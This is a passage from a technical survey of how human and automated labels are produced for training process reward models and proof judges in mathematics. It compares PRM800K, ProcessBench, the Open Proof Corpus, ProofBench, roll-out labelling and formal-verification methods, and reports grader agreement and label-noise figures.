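Rewriting x + 8 as 8 + x in the equation from the first section would be neutral. The paper's main text describes the neutral label differently, as a way to mark ambiguous steps, such as those that are subtly misleading or valid but a poor idea. Under the written instructions, a misleading step might well be negative. Anyone who reuses the data has to decide how to treat neutral steps, and Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting them as positive.

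The work had two phases. In the first, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers rated several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow, many alternatives were repetitive, and some solutions contained long runs of neutral steps. In the second phase, labellers rated the steps of finished solutions up to and including the first negative one. In the equation example, they would mark steps 0 and 1 positive and step 2 negative, and leave step 3 unlabelled.

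The researchers also chose which solutions people saw, looking for "convincing wrong-answer solutions" because an obvious mistake teaches a judge little. In each of ten rounds, they sampled many solutions per problem, scored them with their current process reward model, and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones whose final answer was wrong. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each. After each round, they retrained the model on the new labels.

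Testing this choice directly with human labellers was too expensive, so the team simulated it using a large reward model in their place. They estimated that choosing convincing solutions made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random. But this selection also made the dataset lopsided. Only 13% of the solutions in the second phase reach a right answer, compared with 85% in the first, although about three-quarters of the labelled steps are correct. A judge trained on this data to give one verdict per solution could do well by rejecting nearly everything.

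For quality control, the researchers marked some solutions themselves. Before the second phase, each labeller had to mark 30 of these solutions and agree with the researchers on at least 75%. Every later round included another 10 to 20 hidden check questions. The team dismissed labellers whose work quality fell too far and used common mistakes as teaching material.

Stopping at the first error saves work and, as in ProcessBench, avoids debatable labels on later steps, but it makes the data hard to reuse as a test. In PRM800K's second-phase test set, flawed solutions end at their first error, so a judge could find the error by naming the last step. Zheng and colleagues therefore counted only 90 PRM800K solutions as usable for testing whether a judge can locate errors.

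The other limits come from the data's sources. All 12,000 problems are from MATH, and all the solutions are from one GPT-4-based model, so the data contains only one model's mistakes on one style of problem. The training set also includes 4,500 problems from MATH's test set, which leaves 500 for evaluation. OpenAI's reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78% of those 500.

### Choosing graders and settling disagreements

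Later projects mostly recruited people with more training. ProcessBench used annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. Even they were slower and less accurate on Olympiad problems they weren't sure how to solve. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions, which OpenAI had chosen not to do. This seems right for hard problems, since a grader who can't solve the problem is unlikely to spot a subtle gap. Telling graders to accept other valid methods can address the risk of bias toward the reference solution.

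*MathDebugger* (2025), a dataset of errors in synthetic mathematics problems and answers, used 30 graduate students as annotators. They first solved each question to check that it was sound, then looked for the earliest error in the answer. Two reviewers checked each label, and the team removed all the work of any annotator whose accuracy was below 90%. Simple automatic checks also help. *ProJudge* (2025), a dataset of step labels across several school subjects, sent back any solution in which an annotator had marked a step correct but also given it an error type.

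When graders disagree, a project can ask more people or let the graders compare their reasons. For ProcessBench, three experts looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and the team added up to two more experts until three agreed. The team discarded solutions on which no three agreed, which removed about 30% of the material. For LSR-Ben (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, three annotators did the same task. Those who disagreed read each other's reasons and could change their answers over two rounds, and the project discarded about 15%.

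The tasks differ, so the two discard rates don't show that discussion works better. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also produce agreement because one person gives way. Discarding removes the solutions that are hardest to judge, so a judge's score on ProcessBench measures its skill only on cases that experts could settle.

The most intensive labelling was for Hard2Verify, a test made from 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500 hours of work, or about two and a half hours per solution. The annotators began with a pilot, and reviewers checked their labels three times. They labelled every step, including those after the first error, and marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. Step 3 of the equation example would be wrong under this rule.

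### The Open Proof Corpus

The Open Proof Corpus labels whole proofs as correct or incorrect. Its 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of their country's selection for it. In four weeks they graded 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 competition problems, mostly at high-school level. Each label comes with a short justification, and some proofs also have comments on particular sentences.

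Dekoninck and colleagues first ran a pilot in which four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs. Roughly a third of the proofs had two graders, and the team used their disagreements to rewrite the instructions. Under the final rules, a proof is correct if it would earn at least five marks out of seven. It can contain a small calculation error, omit an easy edge case or skip an obvious step. It fails if it calls a difficult step trivial, leaves out long algebra, generalises from a pattern without proof, or cites a theorem that the judge can't quickly find online.

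During the main grading phase, judges saw the problem, a reference solution if there was one, and the proof without its author's name. They could decline a proof they weren't qualified to grade or mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs. A coordinator reviewed disagreements and talked to judges who had too many. The team tracked the share of the models' proofs that were correct and added harder competitions when it rose too high. In the finished corpus, 43% of the proofs are correct.

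After several hundred proofs, the researchers began giving the judges a summary by o4-mini that listed possible problems in each proof but gave no verdict. The judges still chose the labels themselves, and reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. To check whether the summaries also swayed the labels, the researchers compared how often the labels matched o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

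Two people graded about 10% of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them.

### An open judge trained on the corpus

Dekoninck and colleagues then used the labels to train a judge, OPC-R1-8B. They trained R1-Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 1,733 of the labelled proofs. The reward came from the correct-or-incorrect labels, so the model did not learn from the judges' written comments. The main test used 292 proofs of problems that were not in the training data. A second test used 560 proofs from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

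| Judge | Main test, one verdict | Main test, majority of five | Putnam, one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen3-8B, before training | 70.7% | 71.3% | 72.1% |
| OPC-R1-8B, after training | 83.8% | 88.1% | 75.0% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% | 83.6% |

In the main test, 36% of the proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 64%. The untrained model scored not far above that. Training raised the accuracy of its single verdicts by 13 points and of its majority votes by 17, which put this small open model level with Gemini 2.5 Pro and close to GPT-5.

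The gain on Putnam problems was much smaller, at 2.9 points, and the margin of error on each score is nearly 4 points. The researchers had meant to keep undergraduate problems out of training, although a bug let a few in. The mix of proofs was probably different too, because the best solver got 83% of the Putnam problems right. Still, much of what the model learned seems specific to high-school competition proofs.

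### Grades from 0 to 7

A correct-or-incorrect label doesn't distinguish a proof worth five marks out of seven from a perfect one, or a nearly complete attempt from a blank page. For ProofBench, five experts instead graded 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7 (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*).

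Such grades need a marking scheme for each problem, and the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the schemes from reference solutions. One scheme gives one mark for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two marks for each of three later parts of the argument. It limits a proof with a flawed lemma to five marks. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable. While the team was still refining the method, their main complaint was that schemes often gave marks for merely stating a lemma. The schemes also tended to follow the official solution, so the graders treated them as a guide and gave credit for other valid approaches.

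Before the main work, two experts independently graded 108 proofs and discussed their differences. Two people then graded 41% of the ProofBench proofs, and their grades differed by at most one mark on 87.5% of these. When the gap was larger, they had to agree on whether the proof was wrong (0), partly right (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) or complete (7).

To measure how much the finer scale helps, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts graded them all. Prompted judges then tried to pick the best proof for each problem. A judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" chose proofs with an average grade of 2.48. ProofGrader, which gives grades from 0 to 7, chose proofs with an average of 4.14. Always picking the best proof would have given an average of 4.62.

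The scale may not account for the whole difference. ProofGrader also had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and it combined five separate attempts at grading. Judges without a marking scheme chose worse proofs even when they used the full scale. The value of finer grades also depends on the purpose. The difference between one mark and three is useful to a developer who wants to reward gradual improvement, but not to someone who needs a valid proof, because neither mark indicates one.

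As in the equation example, a grade also depends on its marking scheme. When the researchers gave o3 a different scheme from the one the experts used, its grades matched the experts' grades less closely, even when the same model had written the new scheme from the same prompt. A developer who trains on such grades should include the marking scheme in each training example. Labels from different projects may also conflict. The Open Proof Corpus would accept a proof with a small gap worth one mark, while Hard2Verify treats a solution as wrong if any step is wrong.

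### How far experts agree

Agreement tends to fall when the problems get harder or when there are more possible verdicts. Three more datasets, all from 2026, help show the range of agreement. For *MedPRMBench*, pairs of physicians checked a system's labels on steps of medical reasoning. In *GTBench*, experts judged model-written answers in graph theory, including graduate-level proofs. For *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, two experts graded 65 undergraduate answers before reconciling their marks. Unlike QWK, the kappa in the table gives every disagreement the same weight.

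| Source | What the experts decided | Agreement before reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Whether a competition proof is correct | 90.4% |
| *MedPRMBench* | Whether a step is wrong | 84.7%, kappa 0.69 |
| *GTBench* | Quality of graph theory answers | Kappa 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Zheng and colleagues | First error in flawed Omni-MATH solutions | First three annotators agreed on 47.8% |
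| Ma and colleagues | Grade from 0 to 7 | 87.5% within one mark |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Grade from 0 to 7 | 58% exact, 85% within one mark |
| *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* | Grade for an undergraduate answer | 32.3% exact |

Some of these figures overstate agreement. Both physicians started from the same machine-made labels, and they were counted as agreeing whenever both accepted a label. The ProcessBench figure leaves out the 30% of solutions that were discarded from the test. If those are counted, the first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of all the solutions, including the easy ones.

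The percentages are also hard to compare with the kappas. If the proofs that two people graded in the Open Proof Corpus had the same mix of labels as the rest, its 90.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80, well above the graph theory result.

### What disagreement does to training and testing

Suppose two graders each mislabel 5% of proofs, at random and independently. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the proofs and both are wrong on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. Dekoninck and colleagues reversed this calculation to estimate from 90.4% agreement that each of their judges was wrong about 5% of the time.

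Now test a trained judge against one grader's labels. If the judge is truly right on a share q of the proofs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the grader's, its measured accuracy is

0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.9q

The claim that GPT-5 judges proofs about as well as people do compares it with a human figure of 90.4%. That figure is how often two people agreed, and each of them was probably right more often than that. If a person's labels are right 95% of the time, a perfect judge would score 95% against them, and a judge that is right 95% of the time would score 90.5%, the same as a second person.

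Label errors also make small differences between models less certain. In a test of 292 proofs, about 15 labels would be wrong, while GPT-5's lead over OPC-R1-8B in the majority vote is about 8 proofs.

If 5% of the 1,733 labels are wrong, training rewards the wrong verdict on about 87 proofs. If those errors are random, the judge can't predict them and may still learn to be more accurate than its labels. But most disagreements in the corpus came from overlooked errors, which bias the labels toward "correct". If every mistake is an overlooked error, the same 90.4% agreement implies that graders passed about 8% of the flawed proofs. About one in eight of the proofs labelled correct would then contain an error, while every "incorrect" label would be right. A judge could learn to approve proofs with the kinds of errors its graders tend to miss, and doing so would raise its score on a test labelled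 by the same people.

Agreement doesn't reveal an error that both graders miss. If both missed a flaw in 3% of the proofs, 90.4% agreement would mean an error rate of about 8% instead of 5%.

### How human labels go wrong

Graders overlook errors in ordinary teaching too. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of 87% of student solutions, and when they disagreed, it was often because one of them had missed a mistake. In fewer than 1% of cases in ProcessBench, the annotators agreed that every step was right although the final answer was wrong. Zheng and colleagues removed those solutions, but this check would not have caught a missed error in a solution with a right answer.

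Tired or hurried graders presumably miss more errors. The Open Proof Corpus averaged about 15 gradings per judge per day, assuming every judge worked every day for four weeks. That is far faster than Hard2Verify's pace, though the tasks differ. Repeated check questions, like OpenAI's, can reveal that a labeller's work is getting worse, whether from fatigue or another cause.

Model assistance can make grading easier, but it can also influence the labels. The ProofBench experts could choose to see a model's judgement before they settled on a grade. This is riskier than showing them o4-mini's list of possible problems, because graders can copy a suggested verdict. A project that offers such help should have some proofs graded without it and compare the labels.

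Human-labelled datasets cover a narrow range of problems because experts are scarce and competitions provide good problems with official solutions. PRM800K, the Open Proof Corpus and ProofBench all consist of competition mathematics, and the weak Putnam result shows that a judge trained on such data may improve little even on a similar kind of problem.

The solutions in any fixed dataset also become outdated as models improve, but human labels are expensive to replace. Graders can look more accurate when the solutions come from weak models. When Ma and colleagues had ProofGrader assess proofs from two small models, about 70% of which deserved zero marks, its average error was 0.43 marks, compared with 0.93 on proofs from stronger models. Hard2Verify uses solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Pandit and colleagues found that the open process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B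 scored 37.3 on it at locating the first error, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. The model found the first error in 28% of Hard2Verify's flawed solutions. Hard2Verify's problems are also harder than ProcessBench's and more of them ask for proofs, so the newer solvers explain only part of the difference in scores.

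## Producing labels without human annotators

Hard2Verify's annotators spent about two and a half hours on each solution. At that pace, labelling a training set of 100,000 solutions would take about 250,000 hours, so developers get most of their labels from programs and models. A program can match final answers to a key. In roll-out labelling, a model repeatedly finishes the solution from each step. Developers can also ask a stronger model to mark the steps. If the solution is written in a formal language, a checking tool can test whether each step follows from its premises.

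These methods measure different things, so they can give the same step different labels. In the equation example, step 2 wrongly turns 2x − 6 = 8 into 2x = 2, and step 3 divides by 2 to get x = 1. For the table, we assume that the stronger model makes no mistakes and that two of eight attempts to continue from step 2 still reach x = 7.

| Method | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
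| Answer matching, copied to every step | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Roll-out labelling, yes-or-no labels | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Stronger model, asked for the first error | Correct | Correct | Wrong | No label |
| Formal check of each step separately | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Correct |

Roll-out labelling places the first error one step after it occurs. Step 3 passes the formal check because 2x = 2 implies x = 1.

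### Matching the final answer

Answer matching checks only whether the final answer agrees with the key, so it misses faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer. The key can also be wrong. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that adding some sets of synthetic problems made their judge much worse, and they suspected that some of the problems were unsolvable or had incorrect reference answers.

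A verdict on the whole solution can also serve as a rough label for its steps. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labelled every step "right" if the final answer was right and "wrong" if it wasn't. This mislabels steps 0 and 1 of the equation example. The labels still carry some information about individual steps, because sound steps occur in both right and wrong solutions, while faulty steps occur mostly in wrong ones.

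To limit the harm from mislabelled steps, their process reward model gives each step three probabilities that add up to 1: right (r), wrong (w) and a "buffer" (b) for uncertain cases. For a step labelled "right", training pushes r + βb towards 1, where β is 1 with probability b and 0 otherwise. For a step labelled "wrong", it does the same with w + βb. β is random because, if the buffer always counted, the model could satisfy every label by putting all the probability there.

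The buffer weakens the effect of a label on uncertain steps. If r and w are both 0.2, b is 0.6 and the label is "right", ordinary training would push r up with a gradient of 1/0.2 = 5. With the buffer, the expected gradient is 0.6/0.8 + 0.4/0.2 = 2.75. The last step has no buffer and counts for more in training, since its correctness is most closely tied to the final answer.

The resulting judge had an average F1 of 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for the same base model trained on the dataset's own roll-out step labels. In an experiment with a fifth of the data, plain copying scored 28.5, the buffer raised this to 34.3, and extra weight on the last step raised it to 49.1. Most of the gain therefore came from relying more on the last step, the one whose label is usually right.

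### Labelling steps with roll-outs

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced roll-out labelling as a way to get step labels without human annotators. A model, called the completer, receives the problem and the solution up to step t, and finishes it n times. If aᵢ is the final answer of the i-th attempt and a* is the correct answer, the estimated success rate is

ŝₜ = (1/n) Σ 1[aᵢ = a*]

where 1[ ] equals 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. The *soft label* is ŝₜ itself. The *hard label* is "correct" if at least one attempt succeeds and "wrong" if they all fail. Math-Shepherd's standard setting used eight roll-outs.

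Suppose eight roll-outs start after the faulty step 2 in the equation example. Six continue to x = 1. The other two substitute 1 into the original equation, where the two sides don't match, and then go back and reach x = 7. The soft label is 2/8 = 0.25, and the hard label is "correct", although the step is wrong.

The completer might succeed only 10% of the time from a correct first step in a difficult problem. All eight attempts would then fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, in which case the step is labeled "wrong".

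Both cases follow from one formula. If the completer's true chance of success from a step is s, the chance of a "correct" hard label is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

This formula does not depend on whether the step is right. With eight roll-outs, a wrong step gets the label "correct" 90% of the time if the completer recovers from it 25% of the time, while the sound step with a 10% success rate gets that label only 57% of the time. Roll-outs estimate the chance of future success. Errors usually lower that chance, but so does difficulty, and a capable completer raises it.

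More roll-outs estimate s more precisely, but with 32 of them, the sound step and the wrong one are both almost always labeled "correct". In *Math-Shepherd*'s hand check of 160 steps, hard labels were most accurate with four roll-outs, at 86%, and became less accurate with more, because wrong steps had more chances to succeed. A stricter rule that requires four successes out of eight passes the wrong step only 11% of the time, but it rejects the sound one more than 99% of the time.

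### How the completer affects the labels

Since s depends on the completer, so do the errors in the labels. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) used two completers, one based on Qwen2.5-7B and the other on Llama 3.1 8B, to label the same 1,000 solutions. The hard labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions. A human reader can explain a disputed label by pointing to the step, but two completers may disagree only because one was better at solving the rest of the problem.

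Ding and colleagues studied these errors on ProcessBench, where people had marked the first wrong step. They used eight roll-outs per step and had each completer attempt every problem 16 times from the start. A completer's *self-confidence* on a problem is the share of these full attempts that succeeded.

When self-confidence was low, roll-outs tended to place the first error too early, because the completer failed even after sound steps. The stronger Qwen model placed errors too late mostly on problems it usually solved, where it could recover from a mistake, while Llama's late placements were spread more evenly. The labels were most reliable overall when self-confidence was high, but even then they often placed the error a step or two late.

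Ding and colleagues report noise in 56.2% of the labelled solutions for Llama 3.1 8B and 51.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Using a larger completer doesn't reliably reduce these errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen models with the human step labels in PRM800K. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored lower than a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

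### Repairing roll-out labels

SCAN, a method by Ding and colleagues, uses self-confidence to choose and correct the labels. A small model first attempts each of 7,500 problems from the MATH training set 64 or 128 times. On problems that the model usually solves, solutions with the right answer go straight into the training set, labelled as sound. Only solutions with a wrong answer need roll-outs. This saves a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution would need 80 roll-outs at eight per step.

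The method also adjusts the labels of the steps just before the first one with no successful roll-outs, where a late label is most likely. Instead of "correct", these steps get

min(ŝₜ / SC, 1)

where SC is the completer's self-confidence on the problem. If a model solves a problem half the time from scratch and 40% of the time after a given step, the step's label is 0.8. If it solves the problem 90% of the time from scratch but only 25% of the time after the step, the label is 0.28. The ratio measures how much the step changed the model's prospects, so a sound step in a hard problem loses less credit.

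SCAN reduced the noise from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen, again measured on ProcessBench. Part of this reduction probably comes from leaving out problems that the completer rarely solves. The finished judge scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for a judge trained on ordinary roll-out labels. This is a fairer comparison than the rise from 19.9 that Ding and colleagues report, because 19.9 is the score of the untrained model prompted to act as a judge.

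Xie and colleagues instead repaired the labels with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reads each successful roll-out and checks whether it succeeded by explicitly correcting the step in question. If so, the roll-out counts as a failure for that step. In the equation example, both successful roll-outs went back to fix step 2, so the number of successes falls from two out of eight to zero and the hard label becomes "wrong".

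This doesn't fix the labels of sound steps from which every roll-out failed. To fix those, the researchers trained a judge on the corrected labels and had it score the training steps again. They replaced a label with the judge's score when the two differed by more than a threshold. They repeated this for three rounds, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1.

On the same 128,000 solutions, the average ProcessBench F1 was 30.4 with ordinary roll-out labels, 44.3 after the correction for self-correcting roll-outs, and 57.4 after the three further rounds. The researchers justify replacing labels in these rounds by saying that little noise remains after the first correction, so a label the judge strongly disagrees with is probably wrong. This is doubtful, because in their own check the correction raised agreement with PRM800K's human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3% with the completer and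 checking model they used. The extra rounds clearly helped on ProcessBench, but they can also add the judge's confident mistakes to its next training set.

These judges differ greatly in a way that an average F1 doesn't show. The table shows their results on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, with a judge trained on PRM800K for comparison. All were trained from a Qwen2.5-Math model with 7 billion parameters.

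| Source of the training labels | Average F1 | Omni-MATH: first error found | Omni-MATH: sound solution accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd roll-outs | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Copied verdicts (Sun and colleagues) | 53.0 | 27.7% | 72.6% |
| Corrected roll-outs (Xie and colleagues) | 57.4 | 32.9% | 61.9% |
| SCAN (Ding and colleagues) | 59.1 | 37.8% | 53.1% |
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

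The judge trained on ordinary roll-outs approves almost everything, as expected from the formula for hard labels. Judges trained on the repaired labels find many more errors but also reject many sound solutions, nearly half of them in the case of SCAN's judge. This is possibly because a small model could usually solve the problems SCAN's judge was trained on, so it may classify unfamiliar difficulty as error. A developer filtering out bad solutions might accept this, but one rewarding a model for solving hard problems would withhold the reward from about half of the sound solutions.

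SCAN also cannot remove label errors from solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, because it adds these solutions to the training set as sound without running roll-outs on them.

### Asking a stronger model to mark the steps

A stronger model can mark a solution much as a person would. Given the problem and the numbered steps, it identifies the first wrong step or labels every step. This needs only one response per solution, although a reasoning model's response may be long. The labels reflect the marking model's opinion. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, object that training on such labels merely distils the stronger model's abilities into the smaller one.

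Models judge solutions to harder problems less reliably. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from late 2024, found the first error in 81.6% of the flawed grade-school solutions in ProcessBench and accepted 95.3% of the sound ones. On Omni-MATH, the figures were 55.7% and 68.0%. If it labelled a training set of similarly hard problems, it would mark a step wrong in about a third of the sound solutions. Newer models do better but still misjudge some proofs, as GPT-5's results on the Open Proof Corpus showed.

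Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of solutions that need labeling with ActPRM, the system described in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*. ActPRM is a process reward model with many small output layers, called heads, on top of one shared network. Each head starts from different random values, so the heads tend to disagree on steps where the training data doesn't determine the label.

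1. The judge scores every step of a batch of unlabelled solutions.
2. The system keeps a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average confidence is below 0.95 or the standard deviation of their scores is above 0.005.
3. QwQ-32B, the full successor to the preview model, marks the kept solutions.
4. The judge trains on those solutions and skips the rest.

In a test with 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached an F1 of 67.3 with half of the labels, matching a judge trained on all of them. It scored 3.3 points higher than a judge trained on a random half. The researchers chose the two thresholds by trying 12 combinations on ProcessBench itself, so the result probably overstates the saving in labels a little. Most of the other combinations also did better than random selection, though.

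Duan and colleagues then applied the trained judge to more than a million new solutions and kept about 60% for marking. Training on these gave a score of 75.0, slightly above the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose developers had kept only roll-out labels that a marking model confirmed. The score also exceeded the 71.5 of QwQ-32B-Preview, which suggests that a small judge isn't strictly limited by the model that marks its data. But the comparison is inexact, because the full QwQ-32B did the marking and is presumably better than its preview.

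### Marking solutions that continue after an error

Most training sets, including PRM800K, label steps only up to the first error. This suits short solutions, but reasoning models often make a mistake, notice it and continue correctly. Yang, He and colleagues tested existing process reward models on two groups of solutions with right answers, one without errors and one with errors that the solver later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the first group and 88% of the second. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 79% and 27%.

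To label such solutions, the researchers gave a reasoning model two rules. Under *error propagation*, as in Hard2Verify, a step that relies on an earlier mistake is also wrong. Under *error cessation*, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is correct. Suppose step 3 of the equation example instead read, "With x = 1 the left side is −3 and the right side is 9, so go back: 2x = 14." This step would be correct under error cessation, and the judge would learn to reward the recovery.

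With these rules they collected 1.7 million training samples. They also labelled a matched set of about a million steps with roll-outs, which took roughly 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors. The judge trained on model-marked labels did better than the one trained on roll-out labels for the same solutions. When choosing among 64 solutions from the Qwen model that had generated the training solutions, it reached 78.6% accuracy, compared with 76.0%. The gap was wider for solutions from a Llama model, at 51.8% to 43.6%. That wider gap fits the earlier finding about completers, since Qwen had also produced the roll-outs.

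The judge also scored highest on the researchers' own test of step labels, with a standard F1 of 0.828 against 0.768 for the next best model. That result is less convincing because OpenAI's o1 helped label the test, and a judge trained on one reasoning model's labels may agree with another's for reasons other than accuracy. The best-of-64 results don't have this problem because they depend on final answers.

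### Checking steps with formal tools

Formal tools can label reasoning steps without depending on a completer's luck or a marker's opinion. The 2024 paper *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* trained a verifier on step labels based on where the compiler for Lean 4, a proof-checking language, found the first error. FoVer, a later method by Kamoi and colleagues, uses two other formal tools to make training data for judging ordinary written solutions.

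The first tool, Z3, decides whether logical formulas can all be true. To check a step, a program gives Z3 the step's premises and the negation of its conclusion. If these cannot all be true, the conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose a solution infers C from B and "A implies B". Z3 finds that both premises can be true while C is false, so the step is invalid.

The second tool, Isabelle, checks formal proofs and normally stops at the first error. FoVer avoids this with Isabelle's "sorry" command, which makes the program accept a statement without proof. A script puts the command in every step except one, runs Isabelle, and repeats this for each step. A run takes about three seconds and needs no graphics processor.

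The label therefore means that a step follows from its premises, assuming the other steps are right. This is precise and can be checked reliably, but a step that passes may still be wrong in the solution as a whole. The method would approve step 3 of the equation example, so a developer who wants that step labelled wrong has to add a rule for errors carried forward.

The check can also miss errors in the translation into formal language. FoVer's theorem-proving data comes from word problems that Qwen 2.5 7B translated. In one published example, the formal version calculates somebody's age in 2010 by adding 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to their current age. Isabelle can check the later steps against this assumption, but the labels then have little to do with the original problem. The check may also reject true statements, because an Isabelle step includes the command that is supposed to prove it, and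 an inadequate command would presumably make the step fail.

The training set contains 40,000 steps, half from logic problems and half from word problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong labels. Kamoi and colleagues trained two models on it and tested them on ProcessBench solutions in ordinary language. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 67.4% to 77.3%, and Qwen 2.5 7B from 75.9% to 85.8%. These figures are not comparable with ProcessBench F1, which requires the judge to give a specific location for the error.

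The gains in choosing solutions were smaller. When the judges picked one of seven solutions to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen. With the newer Qwen 3 4B, the average over five tests rose by only 0.7 points, and accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 93.2% to 91.6%.

It isn't obvious why checking formal logic should help a model judge ordinary prose. Kamoi and colleagues suggest this works because the output is the same simple choice between "correct" and "incorrect" whatever the input. *VeriBound* (2026) notes that no theory had explained the transfer and proposes mathematical bounds on a judge's error on new tasks.

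Formal labels can also make a judge too strict. One solution harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step. The untrained Llama model scored the step 1.00, while the trained one scored it 0.68. To keep the checking simple, the researchers also excluded logic proofs that rely on temporary assumptions, including proofs by contradiction, from the training set, so the judge was not trained on errors specific to those proofs.

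### How blind spots spread and how to find them

A judge trained on a model's labels learns to miss the errors that model misses, just as it would with human graders. If the labelling model usually accepts division by an expression that could be zero, the judge will learn to accept it too, and a test set labelled by the same model won't reveal the mistake.

When a model marks the same solution several times, taking the majority vote removes occasional slips but makes consistent mistakes more frequent. If a model misses a certain error 80% of the time, a majority vote over five independent attempts misses it 94% of the time.

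The most direct way to check a labelling method is to run it on solutions that people have already marked, as Ding and colleagues did with ProcessBench and Xie and colleagues did with PRM800K. The developer should keep separate counts of missed errors and false alarms for easy and hard problems, since QwQ-32B-Preview's results would look reassuring on grade-school problems alone. Public test sets may have been in the marking model's training data, so a small private set is safer.

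If no marked solutions are available, a person can check a random sample of the new labels. With a sample of 160 steps, the size used in *Math-Shepherd*, an accuracy near 86% has a margin of error of about 5 points. The sample should include solutions with correct answers to hard problems, because answer matching and roll-outs both tend to miss errors in those solutions.

Developers can use error injection to find which mistakes a labeller misses, which an overall error rate doesn't show. They plant several kinds of error and count how many of each kind the labeller catches. They can test the finished judge in a similar way. Ding and colleagues sorted 60 ProcessBench errors by type and found that SCAN's judge handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. The samples are small, but they suggest that more calculation examples would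 be a poor use of the next round of labelling. Developers can also test for excessive strictness by making harmless changes, such as rounding an intermediate value or rewording a step, and counting how many are marked as errors.

A second labeller from a different model family provides another cheap check. People can then read the steps on which the two disagree, plus some on which they agree, since both models may make the same mistake. With active selection, the developer also needs to sample the solutions the system skipped. ActPRM sends only uncertain cases for marking, so the marking model would never receive an error that every head confidently scored as correct.

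## Human and machine labels compared and combined

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, compares human and machine labels for training judges. The judge trained on human labels was the best of four at locating errors, but only the third best at choosing among solutions.

### Four training sets for the same model

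Zhang and colleagues started each time from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and replaced its output layer with one that scores the steps of a solution. The four judges differed in their training data:

- *Human labels* came from PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels. About 264,000 samples remained after the researchers removed overlaps with the test set.
- *Model marking* used 860,000 solutions by Qwen2-Math models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read each solution and marked its steps.
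- *Roll-out labels* covered the same 860,000 solutions. Qwen2.5-Math models did the roll-outs, and the researchers used hard labels.
- *Math-Shepherd* is an older public set with roll-out labels on about 440,000 solutions.

The researchers tested each judge on ProcessBench and best-of-8. For best-of-8, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to every problem in seven test sets, and the judge chose the solution with the highest product of step scores.

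| Source of labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Omni-MATH: first error found | Omni-MATH: sound solution accepted | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 64.9% |
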